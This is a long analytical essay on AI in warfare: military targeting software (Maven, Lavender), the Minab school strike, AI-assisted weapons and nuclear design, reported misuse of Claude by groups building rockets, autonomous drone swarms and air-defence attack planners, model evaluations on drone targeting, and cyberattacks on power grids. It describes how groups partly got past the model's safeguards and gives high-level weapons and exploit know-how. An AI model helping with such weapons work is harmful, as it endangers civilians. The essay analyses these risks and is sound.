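In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that the United States used in the Iraq war. Probasco writes that the older cell is widely seen as the most efficient in American military history. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because the exercises used practice targets and the 20 people do not include the developers at at least 21 companies who were adjusting the software. Even so, a reduction this large is hard to explain without a real gain in productivity.

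Palantir claims a far larger reduction in work. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that choosing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks for the war with Iran. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relayed the figures in an opinion article. By these figures, Maven cut the work by a factor of 650 to 1,300, compared with about 100 in the army exercises. The army figure is safer to use because Sankar was describing his own company's product.

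Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Lavender and Gospel

Most of the public information about Israel's targeting software comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list at one point had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the system was known to be 90 percent accurate and that they mostly just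 confirmed the target was a man. One officer put the time per target at about 20 seconds (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Fortune said it could not verify the account.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, selects buildings. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarised, said Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". The later report also described a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

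The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. The IDF said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it did not contain a list of people approved for attack. It also said that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

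The two accounts contradict each other on whether software scored people. They could both be accurate about human review, since the IDF described its directives and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that outsiders could not fully check the claims without access to the systems.

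### Why a list can be mostly wrong

The share of correct names on a target list depends on how rare combatants are, as well as on how accurate the software is. For example, software might scan a million people, of whom 1 percent, or 10,000, are combatants. It flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. These rates are invented and do not describe Lavender or Maven.

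correct flags: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

wrong flags: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

share correct: 9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15 percent

About 85 percent of the people on the list are therefore civilians, because there were 99 times as many civilians as soldiers. At a military base with 500 soldiers and 500 civilians, the same software would flag 450 soldiers and 25 civilians, and about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. So software that works well on a battlefield can still flag mostly civilians when it scans a whole population.

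The 90 percent figure reported for Lavender is ambiguous for the same reason. If it means that 90 percent of the people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not. If it means that the system recognised 90 percent of militants, it does not show how many civilians were on the list.

A second check can remove most of the errors if it is independent, meaning that it does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The table shows how different reviews would affect the 58,500 flags. Each full check, like the first, passes 90 percent of combatants and 5 percent of civilians. The fourth row assumes that half of the wrongly flagged civilians look like combatants in the data that both checks use, so the reviewer passes all of that half. The last row assumes that all the combatants and half of the flagged civilians are male.

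| Review | Combatants left | Civilians left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| One independent check | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| Two independent checks | 7,290 | 124 | 98% |
| One check that shares half of the errors | 8,100 | 25,988 | 24% |
| Confirming only that the person is male | 9,000 | 24,750 | 27% |

Independent checks also remove some correct targets, and the second one raises the number of combatants missing from the list to 2,710. They also take time. At half an hour per flag, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 37 days to review the list once. At 20 seconds per flag, they would finish in a little over three hours, but a reviewer can do little more in 20 seconds than look at the record that produced the flag. Time pressure therefore makes a check less independent as well as less thorough. People also tend to trust a machine's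 recommendation, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House warned that this bias could make approval a formality (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so the public account of what went wrong comes mainly from unnamed officials.

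The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target in the data it passed to CENTCOM, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reports that an American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. It also reports that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

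CNN's sources said, however, that the databases contained alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays Bloomberg's finding that the Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. It also reports that the team at CENTCOM had shrunk from ten people to one, and that none of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

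Reports disagree about AI's role. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought the school had probably reached the strike list through the older, manual process. Klare wrote that it had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, although he too considered human error the most likely cause. In either case the data was wrong, and a reviewer who relied on the same record had little chance of catching the mistake. The fourth row of the table describes this situation. An up-to-date satellite image or an internet search would have provided an independent check. Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

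The military was also slow to learn from the strike. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But CENTCOM restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, information that commanders still choosing targets could have used.

### Whether faster targeting changes war

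A faster targeting process can bring new targets within reach as well as increase the number of strikes. If a missile truck moves every hour and approval takes three hours, the truck is safe however many aircraft are waiting. If approval takes ten minutes, it becomes possible to hit the truck before it moves. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Karp has claimed that a system that shortens the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

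The war with Iran tested this idea on a large scale. Cooper did not name the AI tools used, but said they had cut work from hours or days to seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined data on enemy positions, identified the best-placed unit and proposed how it should attack. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence targets.

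Press accounts give the software a larger role. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's unnamed sources as saying that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Albergotti described a more modest job for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

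American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what had been possible before Maven, but notes that precise data on the earlier period are not public. The first day is also a generous measure of speed, because planners had years to prepare the list of fixed targets. There is better evidence that AI sped up the most urgent tasks. The head of the Air Force's special operations command said that AI had cut the time for getting threat warnings to pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

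Sceptics reply that once targeting is fast, something else holds an army back. The number of strikes follows the slower of two processes:

strikes per day = the smaller of (targets approved per day, weapons delivered per day)

If an air force can deliver 1,000 weapons a day but approve only 100 targets, better software can raise its strikes tenfold. Approving more than 1,000 targets a day would not add any strikes. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, well below the first day's total, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500. Rudaw's article put Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day. Even if that is far too high, the software probably did not limit the daily number. It is unclear from these figures how much of the slowdown came from a shortage of munitions or aircraft and how much from a shortage of targets worth hitting.

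By July, targets were running short. Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Software can propose new targets indefinitely, but the enemy has a limited number of important ones, such as air-defence batteries. As these are destroyed, each further strike achieves less, and the temptation to accept weaker evidence grows.

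Verification also set a limit, though commanders could ignore it. At Minab, obeying the alerts about old intelligence would have slowed the campaign. Faster software does not seem to have made up for weaker checks elsewhere either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's image recognition reduced civilian harm in Somalia after the US military introduced it there in December 2017. Harm increased, but the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the increase cannot be attributed to Maven.

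The political result is the clearest evidence against the stronger claims for speed. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Yet in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The record supports him, since Iran did not give in even though Maven helped the United States destroy a great deal quickly.

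### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Maven and the missiles it helps to direct together form a software-driven weapon, but the program alone cannot hurt anyone. It makes its owner's existing firepower more effective, so the benefit grows with the supply of weapons, and an army without ammunition gains nothing. Maven reduces the number of staff an attack needs, but each strike still uses up a weapon, whereas the atomic bomb reduced the number of aircraft needed.

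An opponent can also make targeting software less effective. One interviewee in the Air Force Times article said that automatic targeting detected less than half of the targets in Ukraine because the rest were camouflaged. A defender who has been warned can hide, move or build decoys, so the effect of targeting software is much less certain than that of a nuclear explosion over a city.

The system's potential for mass killing depends on which targets its owner chooses. If 13,000 strikes killed 100,000 people, each strike would kill about eight on average. Ordinary bombs can do that if they hit occupied homes instead of radar sites. Finding that many occupied homes was once a large job for an intelligence service. If the accounts of Lavender and Where's Daddy? are accurate, software has already done much of that job. A government willing to kill on this scale would then mainly need enough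 weapons and people prepared to approve the target list.

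## How AI is used to develop weapons

Faster targeting does little for an army that lacks suitable weapons, and a new weapon usually takes years to develop. Engineers set requirements, then design, simulate, manufacture, test and correct the weapon, often repeating the cycle many times. AI can already do much of the work at some of these steps but very little at others.

### What software can replace at each step

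A team building a small guided rocket starts with a *requirement*, a document that sets the weapon's range, accuracy and cost. A language model can draft this document and compare the plan with published details of rival weapons, but it cannot predict what the weapon will face in use. Iraq's Scud missiles, for example, were much faster than the targets specified in the requirement for the Patriot air-defense system.

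Next, the team designs the rocket's body, electronics and control software. AI probably saves the most work at this stage, since it can write and revise most of the code.

The team then simulates the rocket's flight before building anything. Computers have done these calculations for decades, but people had to set them up. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, gave a language model a hand-drawn diagram of a fusion fuel capsule and a request in plain English. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, the model prepared the input files, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new capsule design.

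Software can direct manufacturing machines and inspect what they make. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that uses AI to measure each layer of a 3D-printed part during printing, including on a part too large for an ordinary CT scan. A team building a rocket would still need metal, propellant and a printer.

A test flight can reveal what the simulation left out, such as a loose connector or a motor that burns unevenly. AI can help plan the flight and analyse the data, but a simulation can replace the flight only if earlier flights have shown it to be reliable. An AI model may repair faulty code in minutes, but correcting a faulty motor takes longer because the team has to make another one.

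The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads, used AI throughout the development of a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The 11-foot vehicle measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. Engineers designed it with a commercial frontier model and two supercomputers, 3D-printed it, and dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. NNSA (2026) described the process as 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. 3Dnatives (2026), a trade publication on 3D printing, reported that the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is closer to five times faster.

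It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI and how much from 3D printing. In addition, a test vehicle has to work only once, soon after it is built, while a warhead has to work after decades in storage. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* mentions faster and cheaper development of new weapons only as a future possibility.

### Four groups that used Claude

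Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of weapons development with commercial AI. It describes four groups that used the company's model Claude to develop weapons or the software for them. According to Anthropic, all four already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The company banned the accounts it could link to them.

One group, in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers. They ran several copies at once and had one write code, another do research and a third review the code. With this help they adapted an open-source autopilot to a cheap flight computer of the kind found in phones, and then simulated the rocket's flight.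 Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

The group fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had a working weapon. First tests of rockets often fail, and the cause could have been the code, the hardware or the launch. The members' quick return to Claude suggests that AI sped up their work on a fix, although they would still have needed another rocket to test it. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so the ban will not necessarily end the project.

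Anthropic did not name the group. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control the area. Houthi ballistic missiles had already hit or nearly hit ships 300 to 600 kilometres away, shots that the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point called significant feats of marksmanship. If the group belonged to the Houthis, success would have made them less dependent on foreign designs, but they already had guided missiles.

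A small team in Russia, which Anthropic believes was made up of freelancers, began work on a swarm of FPV attack drones in May 2026. Claude helped write the software for coordinating the drones, steering them by camera and deciding whether to attack, observe or return. The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. It trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. It tested the swarm in simulation, and Anthropic did not report any flights. The team claimed that the Russian defence ministry funded it, but Anthropic could not verify this.

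A user in China built software to plan attacks on air defences. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. It also ranked targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot batteries. The user also connected the program to another AI model running on an internal network. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. It reported that the program worked, but reported no evidence that the Chinese armed forces had adopted it.

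In the remaining case, also from China, Claude mostly wrote documents for a user who was developing a system to intercept torpedoes. It drafted a technical specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages, meant to win a defence manufacturer's approval. It also criticised each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer, and wrote parts of the software that would aim and time the interception. The project was still at an early stage, since certification and trials would have followed approval.

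These accounts are probably reliable about what users asked Claude to do, because Anthropic holds the conversations. They are less reliable about what happened elsewhere. The company acknowledged that it could see little of the wider programme in Yemen, and it inferred who the users were partly from account data. It did not publish the full conversations, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. Because it chose its most notable cases, they do not show how common such use is.

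Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. An account of Claude replacing a team of rocket engineers advertises Claude's abilities, even when it describes misuse. However, the company admitted that its safeguards had failed to block some of the work, and it had no obvious reason to invent that.

Above all, the cases do not measure *uplift*, how much more the groups could do with AI than with the other tools available to them. Measuring it would require comparing these groups with similar ones working without AI.

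### Tests of weapons engineering

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the threat report, describes experiments in which AI models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone. Each model worked from a written brief. After writing the software, it launched the drone and received the data a human engineer would get from a test flight. It could then revise the code and fly again, usually for a total of 12 launches.

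In the main task, the drone had to use its camera, without satellite navigation, to hit a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The researchers marked the vehicle in the first image only. They made the task harder by having the vehicle move or evade, painting it in dull colours or camouflage, and adding decoys. In a second task, the drone had to find a target and drop a weight within five metres of it, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

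| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits on a moving car | Hits across all nine settings | Drops within 5 m of a weaving target in gusty wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | Almost none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | Almost none |

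Each setting in the main task had only five trials of 12 launches, and launches within a trial shared much of their code, so the gap between 80 and 70 percent may be due to chance, though the gap between 80 and 5 percent is not. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Even when the car was just a dull colour, Opus 5's hit rate fell to 8 percent and the other models never hit it.

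A third task required the drone to fly a route with unreliable satellite navigation. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres from its destination and the two Mythos models slightly under 30. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept using the bad signal and missed by more than 100 metres. Every model failed when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position.

Opus 5 seems to have done best partly because it wrote a small simulation of the drone and tested its code there before using up a launch. No other model did this. It also made smaller changes between flights, so it was less likely to break code that already worked. These are ordinary habits of good engineers, and they reduce the number of physical tests a project needs.

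The results are better evidence of a gap between stronger and weaker models than of the speed of progress, because the table does not follow one line of models over several years. Kimi K3 matters because the Chinese company Moonshot released its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without a company monitoring its use. On drops against a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 came within five metres on 53 percent of flights, compared with 76 percent for Opus 5.

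Simulated hit rates do not carry over directly to a battlefield. The simulated drones had no hardware faults, and the graphics were much simpler than a real landscape. But the models also had no internet access, existing code from other projects or human help, which a real team could have. Anthropic considers the scores a minimum for that reason. This is plausible for the software, but the experiments cannot show whether a team could build a drone that the software would work on.

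The company also tested targeting. Mythos Preview estimated where 6,000 photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. Champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres, although on different pictures. In another test, models tried to find the homes of 1,697 people from a week of their Twitter posts. The best median error was about 20 kilometres, but at least one model came within a kilometre for 8 percent of the users, mostly because those users had mentioned places such as a dormitory or a street. That accuracy can be enough for an intelligence service to start watching someone, but a weapon needs an exact and current position, which these tests did not cover.

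### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

Simulation has replaced testing more for nuclear weapons than for any other kind of weapon. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions, the last in September 1992. Since then its scientists have relied on computer codes and smaller experiments to judge whether ageing warheads would still work.

A computer code that simulates a nuclear weapon divides the weapon into many small cells. For each cell and each short time step, it calculates how the conventional explosive compresses the nuclear material, how the chain reaction grows and how the energy spreads. Theory does not give some quantities in these equations precisely enough, especially for metals under extreme pressure, so scientists adjusted the codes until their results matched measurements from past explosions.

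The codes are most trustworthy for warheads similar to those the United States has already exploded. Two codes can agree on every past test and still give different answers for a new design, and without another explosion it is hard to tell which is right. A state that stole the code would gain a great deal because it would also get the adjustments, whereas a state that wrote its own with the help of AI would have no test results to check it against.

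Experiments without a nuclear explosion provide some of the missing data. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the other laboratory that designs warheads, X-ray machines film mock materials as explosives crush them inward. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to reach temperatures and densities like those in an exploding weapon. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by the watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, argues that the public should pay close attention to Livermore's work on AI because the laboratory combines such facilities with secret data and powerful computers.

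AI can make the codes faster to use. Scientists train a *surrogate model* on the inputs and outputs of many full simulations so that it can estimate the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, reports that surrogates are speeding up its stockpile simulations dramatically. But a surrogate also learns any errors in the code, so it speeds up the search for a design without making the physics more certain. Real test data is also scarce, which is why one aim of a programme that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up in 2019 has been machine learning from sparse data.

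### AI at the American weapons laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories began using commercial language models for secret work in 2025. In August, Los Alamos launched OpenAI models on its supercomputer Venado and announced that Livermore and Sandia would use them too. According to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*, Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was helping researchers study how plutonium ages. NNSA official David Hoagland told a Senate committee in 2025 that Livermore's El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, was running full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons.

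In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reported that seven of the programme's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material after an attack. Others involve getting designs to the factories faster and searching the records of old weapons tests, some on film or in handwritten notes. That search could give scientists more test data without a new explosion.

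In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams (2026) wrote that Genesis would improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He wants to be able to produce new types of nuclear weapon quickly, and argued that this would discourage Russia and China from seeking an advantage with new types of their own. They could also respond by trying to develop weapons faster themselves, as countries in arms races usually do. Williams distinguished design from the decision to use a weapon, which he said belongs to the president alone.

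Design is only part of the work, however. The Los Alamos Study Group, another watchdog, relayed the two design laboratories' statements that they had made warhead-design computing 20 times faster. Suppose that such computing takes up a share p of a project's total time and that nothing else changes:

time remaining = 1 − p + p/20

If computing accounts for 20 percent of a 15-year project, speeding it up would still leave a project of a little over 12 years. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, wants to cut such projects to about five years, according to the Exchange Monitor (2026). Faster computing alone could achieve this only if computing had previously taken up 70 percent of the time. Otherwise, the other steps would have to become much faster too. Budil called for more urgency and closer cooperation between sites.

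The slowest part at present seems to be making *pits*, the plutonium cores that start the explosion in modern warheads. The law requires Los Alamos to make 30 in 2026, but the laboratory and NNSA hope to reach that rate only by 2028. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA requested $4.9 billion for plutonium production in the 2027 budget, almost ten times the $499 million for its new programme to develop weapons faster. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* lists eight research, development and production sites behind the American stockpile, and the United States still needs all of them even though it has some of the world's best weapons codes.

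### Whether cheaper design means cheaper weapons

The security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI to spread the ability to design weapons by making expertise available to more people. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) wrote of the group in Yemen, "Expect more of this." One of his readers, Clive Robinson, replied that using a phone to guide a drone or rocket was a group project for second-year undergraduates, and that plenty of open-source code already existed.

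Both could be right, since the knowledge may be public while few people have the time and skill to apply it, especially in a poor country at war. The group in Yemen evidently found it worthwhile to give the job to Claude, even with many of its requests blocked. AI seems to help such groups more by saving labour than by providing secret information.

How much that saving matters depends on how many weapons a group wants to build:

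total cost = design cost + number of weapons × cost per weapon

Cheaper design helps a small group get started much more than it helps anyone build a large arsenal. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a rocket costs $1 million and building each one costs $10,000. If AI cuts the design cost by 90 percent, the total for ten rockets falls from $1.1 million to $200,000, but the total for 10,000 rockets falls only from $101 million to $100.1 million. Each weapon still requires materials and labour, and Anthropic also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to constrain weapons makers for now.

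AI could also lower the cost of each weapon. Good software can make up for cheap parts, as the group in Yemen was attempting with its phone-type computer, and better simulation can reduce the number of rockets lost in tests. AI can also help to obtain materials. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for goods under European export controls. These savings are plausible for drones and small rockets, whose parts are mostly ordinary commercial products. But guided drones already cost only a few hundred dollars in Ukraine, so AI cannot make such weapons much cheaper for an army that can buy them, and groups without a supplier stand to gain the most.

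Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for the opposing view, that materials and production limit weapons development more than design does. The Hiroshima bomb used a design so simple that its makers did not test it with a nuclear explosion first, and its general principle has been public for decades. The lack of enriched uranium kept other countries from copying it. AI might help to design an enrichment plant, but a government would still have to build it, supply it with uranium and run it, probably for years, while other countries tried to find it.

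## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Around 2009 and 2010, a program called Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing the speed at which they spun. In this kind of attack, the attacker supplies only code, which makes the victim's own machines do the damage. The attacker needs no explosives or missiles, so shortages of materials and factories are not an obstacle. The difficulties are reaching the right machines and using them to do enough harm.

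### From a flaw in software to deaths

An attacker who wants to black out a city first needs a way into the power company's computers. The attacker can find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it, but a stolen password often works just as well.

Either one usually leads only to the company's office network, which handles email and bills. A separate network of industrial computers, called *operational technology*, opens and closes the switches that carry the power. The attacker has to get from the office network to the industrial one unnoticed, which can take months. Some industrial networks have no outside connection, so someone has to carry the code in on a USB stick.

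Controlling the machinery also takes engineering knowledge. Max Smeets, an ETH Zurich researcher who wrote a book on why states struggle to build cyber forces, said that an attacker has to understand both the code and how the grid or dam itself works (*Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Hear This Idea podcast). The makers of Stuxnet, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, built a replica of part of the Natanz plant with centrifuges from Libya and repeatedly tested the program on them.

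Hackers can interrupt a service more easily than they can cause physical damage. Operators can close a switch that a hacker has opened, and many machines have safety devices that no computer can override. In a 2007 test, however, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending harmful commands to its circuit breakers. Large transformers are a greater concern, because manufacturers build them to order and a replacement can take more than a year.

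Deaths follow the other effects of an outage, and their number depends mostly on how long the outage continues. Hospitals have backup generators and homes stay warm for a while, but fuel, clean water and medicine eventually run out.

Most cyberattacks on infrastructure never get past the office network. In 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast, but they never reached the systems that run the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, partly because the attack had left it unable to bill customers and partly to keep the attack from spreading. Attackers can therefore disrupt physical operations without controlling any machinery, if the victim is unsure how far they have got.

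### What cyberattacks have done so far

Stuxnet worked partly because its victims did not recognise it as an attack. It closed valves or altered centrifuge speeds seemingly at random, and Smeets said that Iran fired some of its scientists for what seemed to be their mistakes. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. The deception would be much harder to repeat, because Iranian engineers would now suspect an attack as soon as centrifuges began to fail.

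Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has the longest record of attacks on power grids. In December 2015, it cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Engineers restored it by driving to the substations and closing switches by hand. A year later, the unit blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The software used in the Kyiv attack also included a component meant to disable protective equipment, which might have led to lasting damage, but it failed because of a programming error.

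In June 2017 the same unit released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and made computers unusable. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to tax software and then spread around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, so its makers evidently could not control where it went. One of its exploits relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier.

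The best test of a sudden mass failure was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update came from a trusted supplier and reached machines around the world within minutes, which is better access than any attacker has had. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day, and a later study found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals, but no study has linked the outage to a large number of deaths. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and published instructions for repairing the computers. An attacker would have tried to destroy data and prevent repairs, so a deliberate attack could do more harm.

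Known deaths from cyberattacks are far fewer than the 100,000 that the test of scale requires. Patrick Cirenza wrote in 2016 that it was generally accepted that no one had died as a direct result of a cyberattack. That is no longer quite true. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death, and that an attack on the company that ran its laboratories had caused the delay.

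Restraint may explain part of this record. Smeets noted that many countries have set up military cyber commands since about 2010, but that few carry out destructive operations. Some commands, such as Germany's, need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, so they have trouble training and keeping staff. But restraint is a poor explanation for Russia's record in Ukraine, because Russia was already bombing power stations. By November 2022, its missiles and drones had left about ten million Ukrainians without electricity, far more than Sandworm's known grid attacks affected.

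### How many people a long blackout could kill

Hurricane Maria provides a rough way to estimate the deaths from a very long blackout. The storm destroyed much of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died over the next five months or so than would have in normal times. The island had about 3.3 million people. Applying the same death rate to the roughly 340 million people in the United States gives:

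3,000 / 3.3 million × 340 million ≈ 309,000 deaths

This is about three times the threshold for scale. But a survey led by Harvard researchers found that households in Puerto Rico went without power for an average of 84 days up to the end of 2017. If deaths rise in proportion to the length of the outage, a nationwide blackout would kill about 3,700 people a day.

| Average time without power, nationwide | Estimated deaths |
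|---|---|
| 6 hours | 900 |
| 1 day | 3,700 |
| 1 week | 26,000 |
| 4 weeks | 103,000 |
| 12 weeks, as in Puerto Rico | 309,000 |

The lower rows can be checked against the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada. It lasted about a day in New York, a city of some eight million people. The same calculation gives 87 deaths for the city, and a study published in 2012 estimated about 90. The match is partly luck, since a one-day summer blackout in New York differs in many ways from months without power in Puerto Rico.

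The figure of 309,000 is best treated as a rough ceiling, because the storm also destroyed homes, blocked roads and damaged hospitals, and that damage caused some of the deaths. No cyberattack has come close to keeping the power off for weeks, even in one region. An attacker would also have to prepare many separate operations and carry them out together, because the United States has three main grids run by many companies with different equipment.

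The ceiling is not strict, however. Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, but much less help would be available if the whole country lost power. A blackout in a northern winter could also be deadlier than one in the Caribbean. The death count is also uncertain, as the Harvard survey's margin of error ran from about 800 to 8,500.

So a cyberattack could kill roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb if it cut power to the whole country for about four weeks. The attack would probably have to destroy equipment, because crews can undo most other kinds of interference much sooner.

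### What AI models can now do

Since April 2026, AI has made the early steps of an attack much easier. That month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that Zhou later called a cyber nuclear weapon. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them.

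Mythos Preview can also use a *patch*, an update that fixes a flaw, to write an exploit for computers that have not yet installed it. Comparing the software before and after the update reveals the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without giving them the source code. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits, at about $2,000 each, that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. To use them, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

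It also wrote eight working exploits from 18 patches for the Firefox browser, the first in just under an hour. The same work has often taken people weeks. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, the security company Mandiant found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

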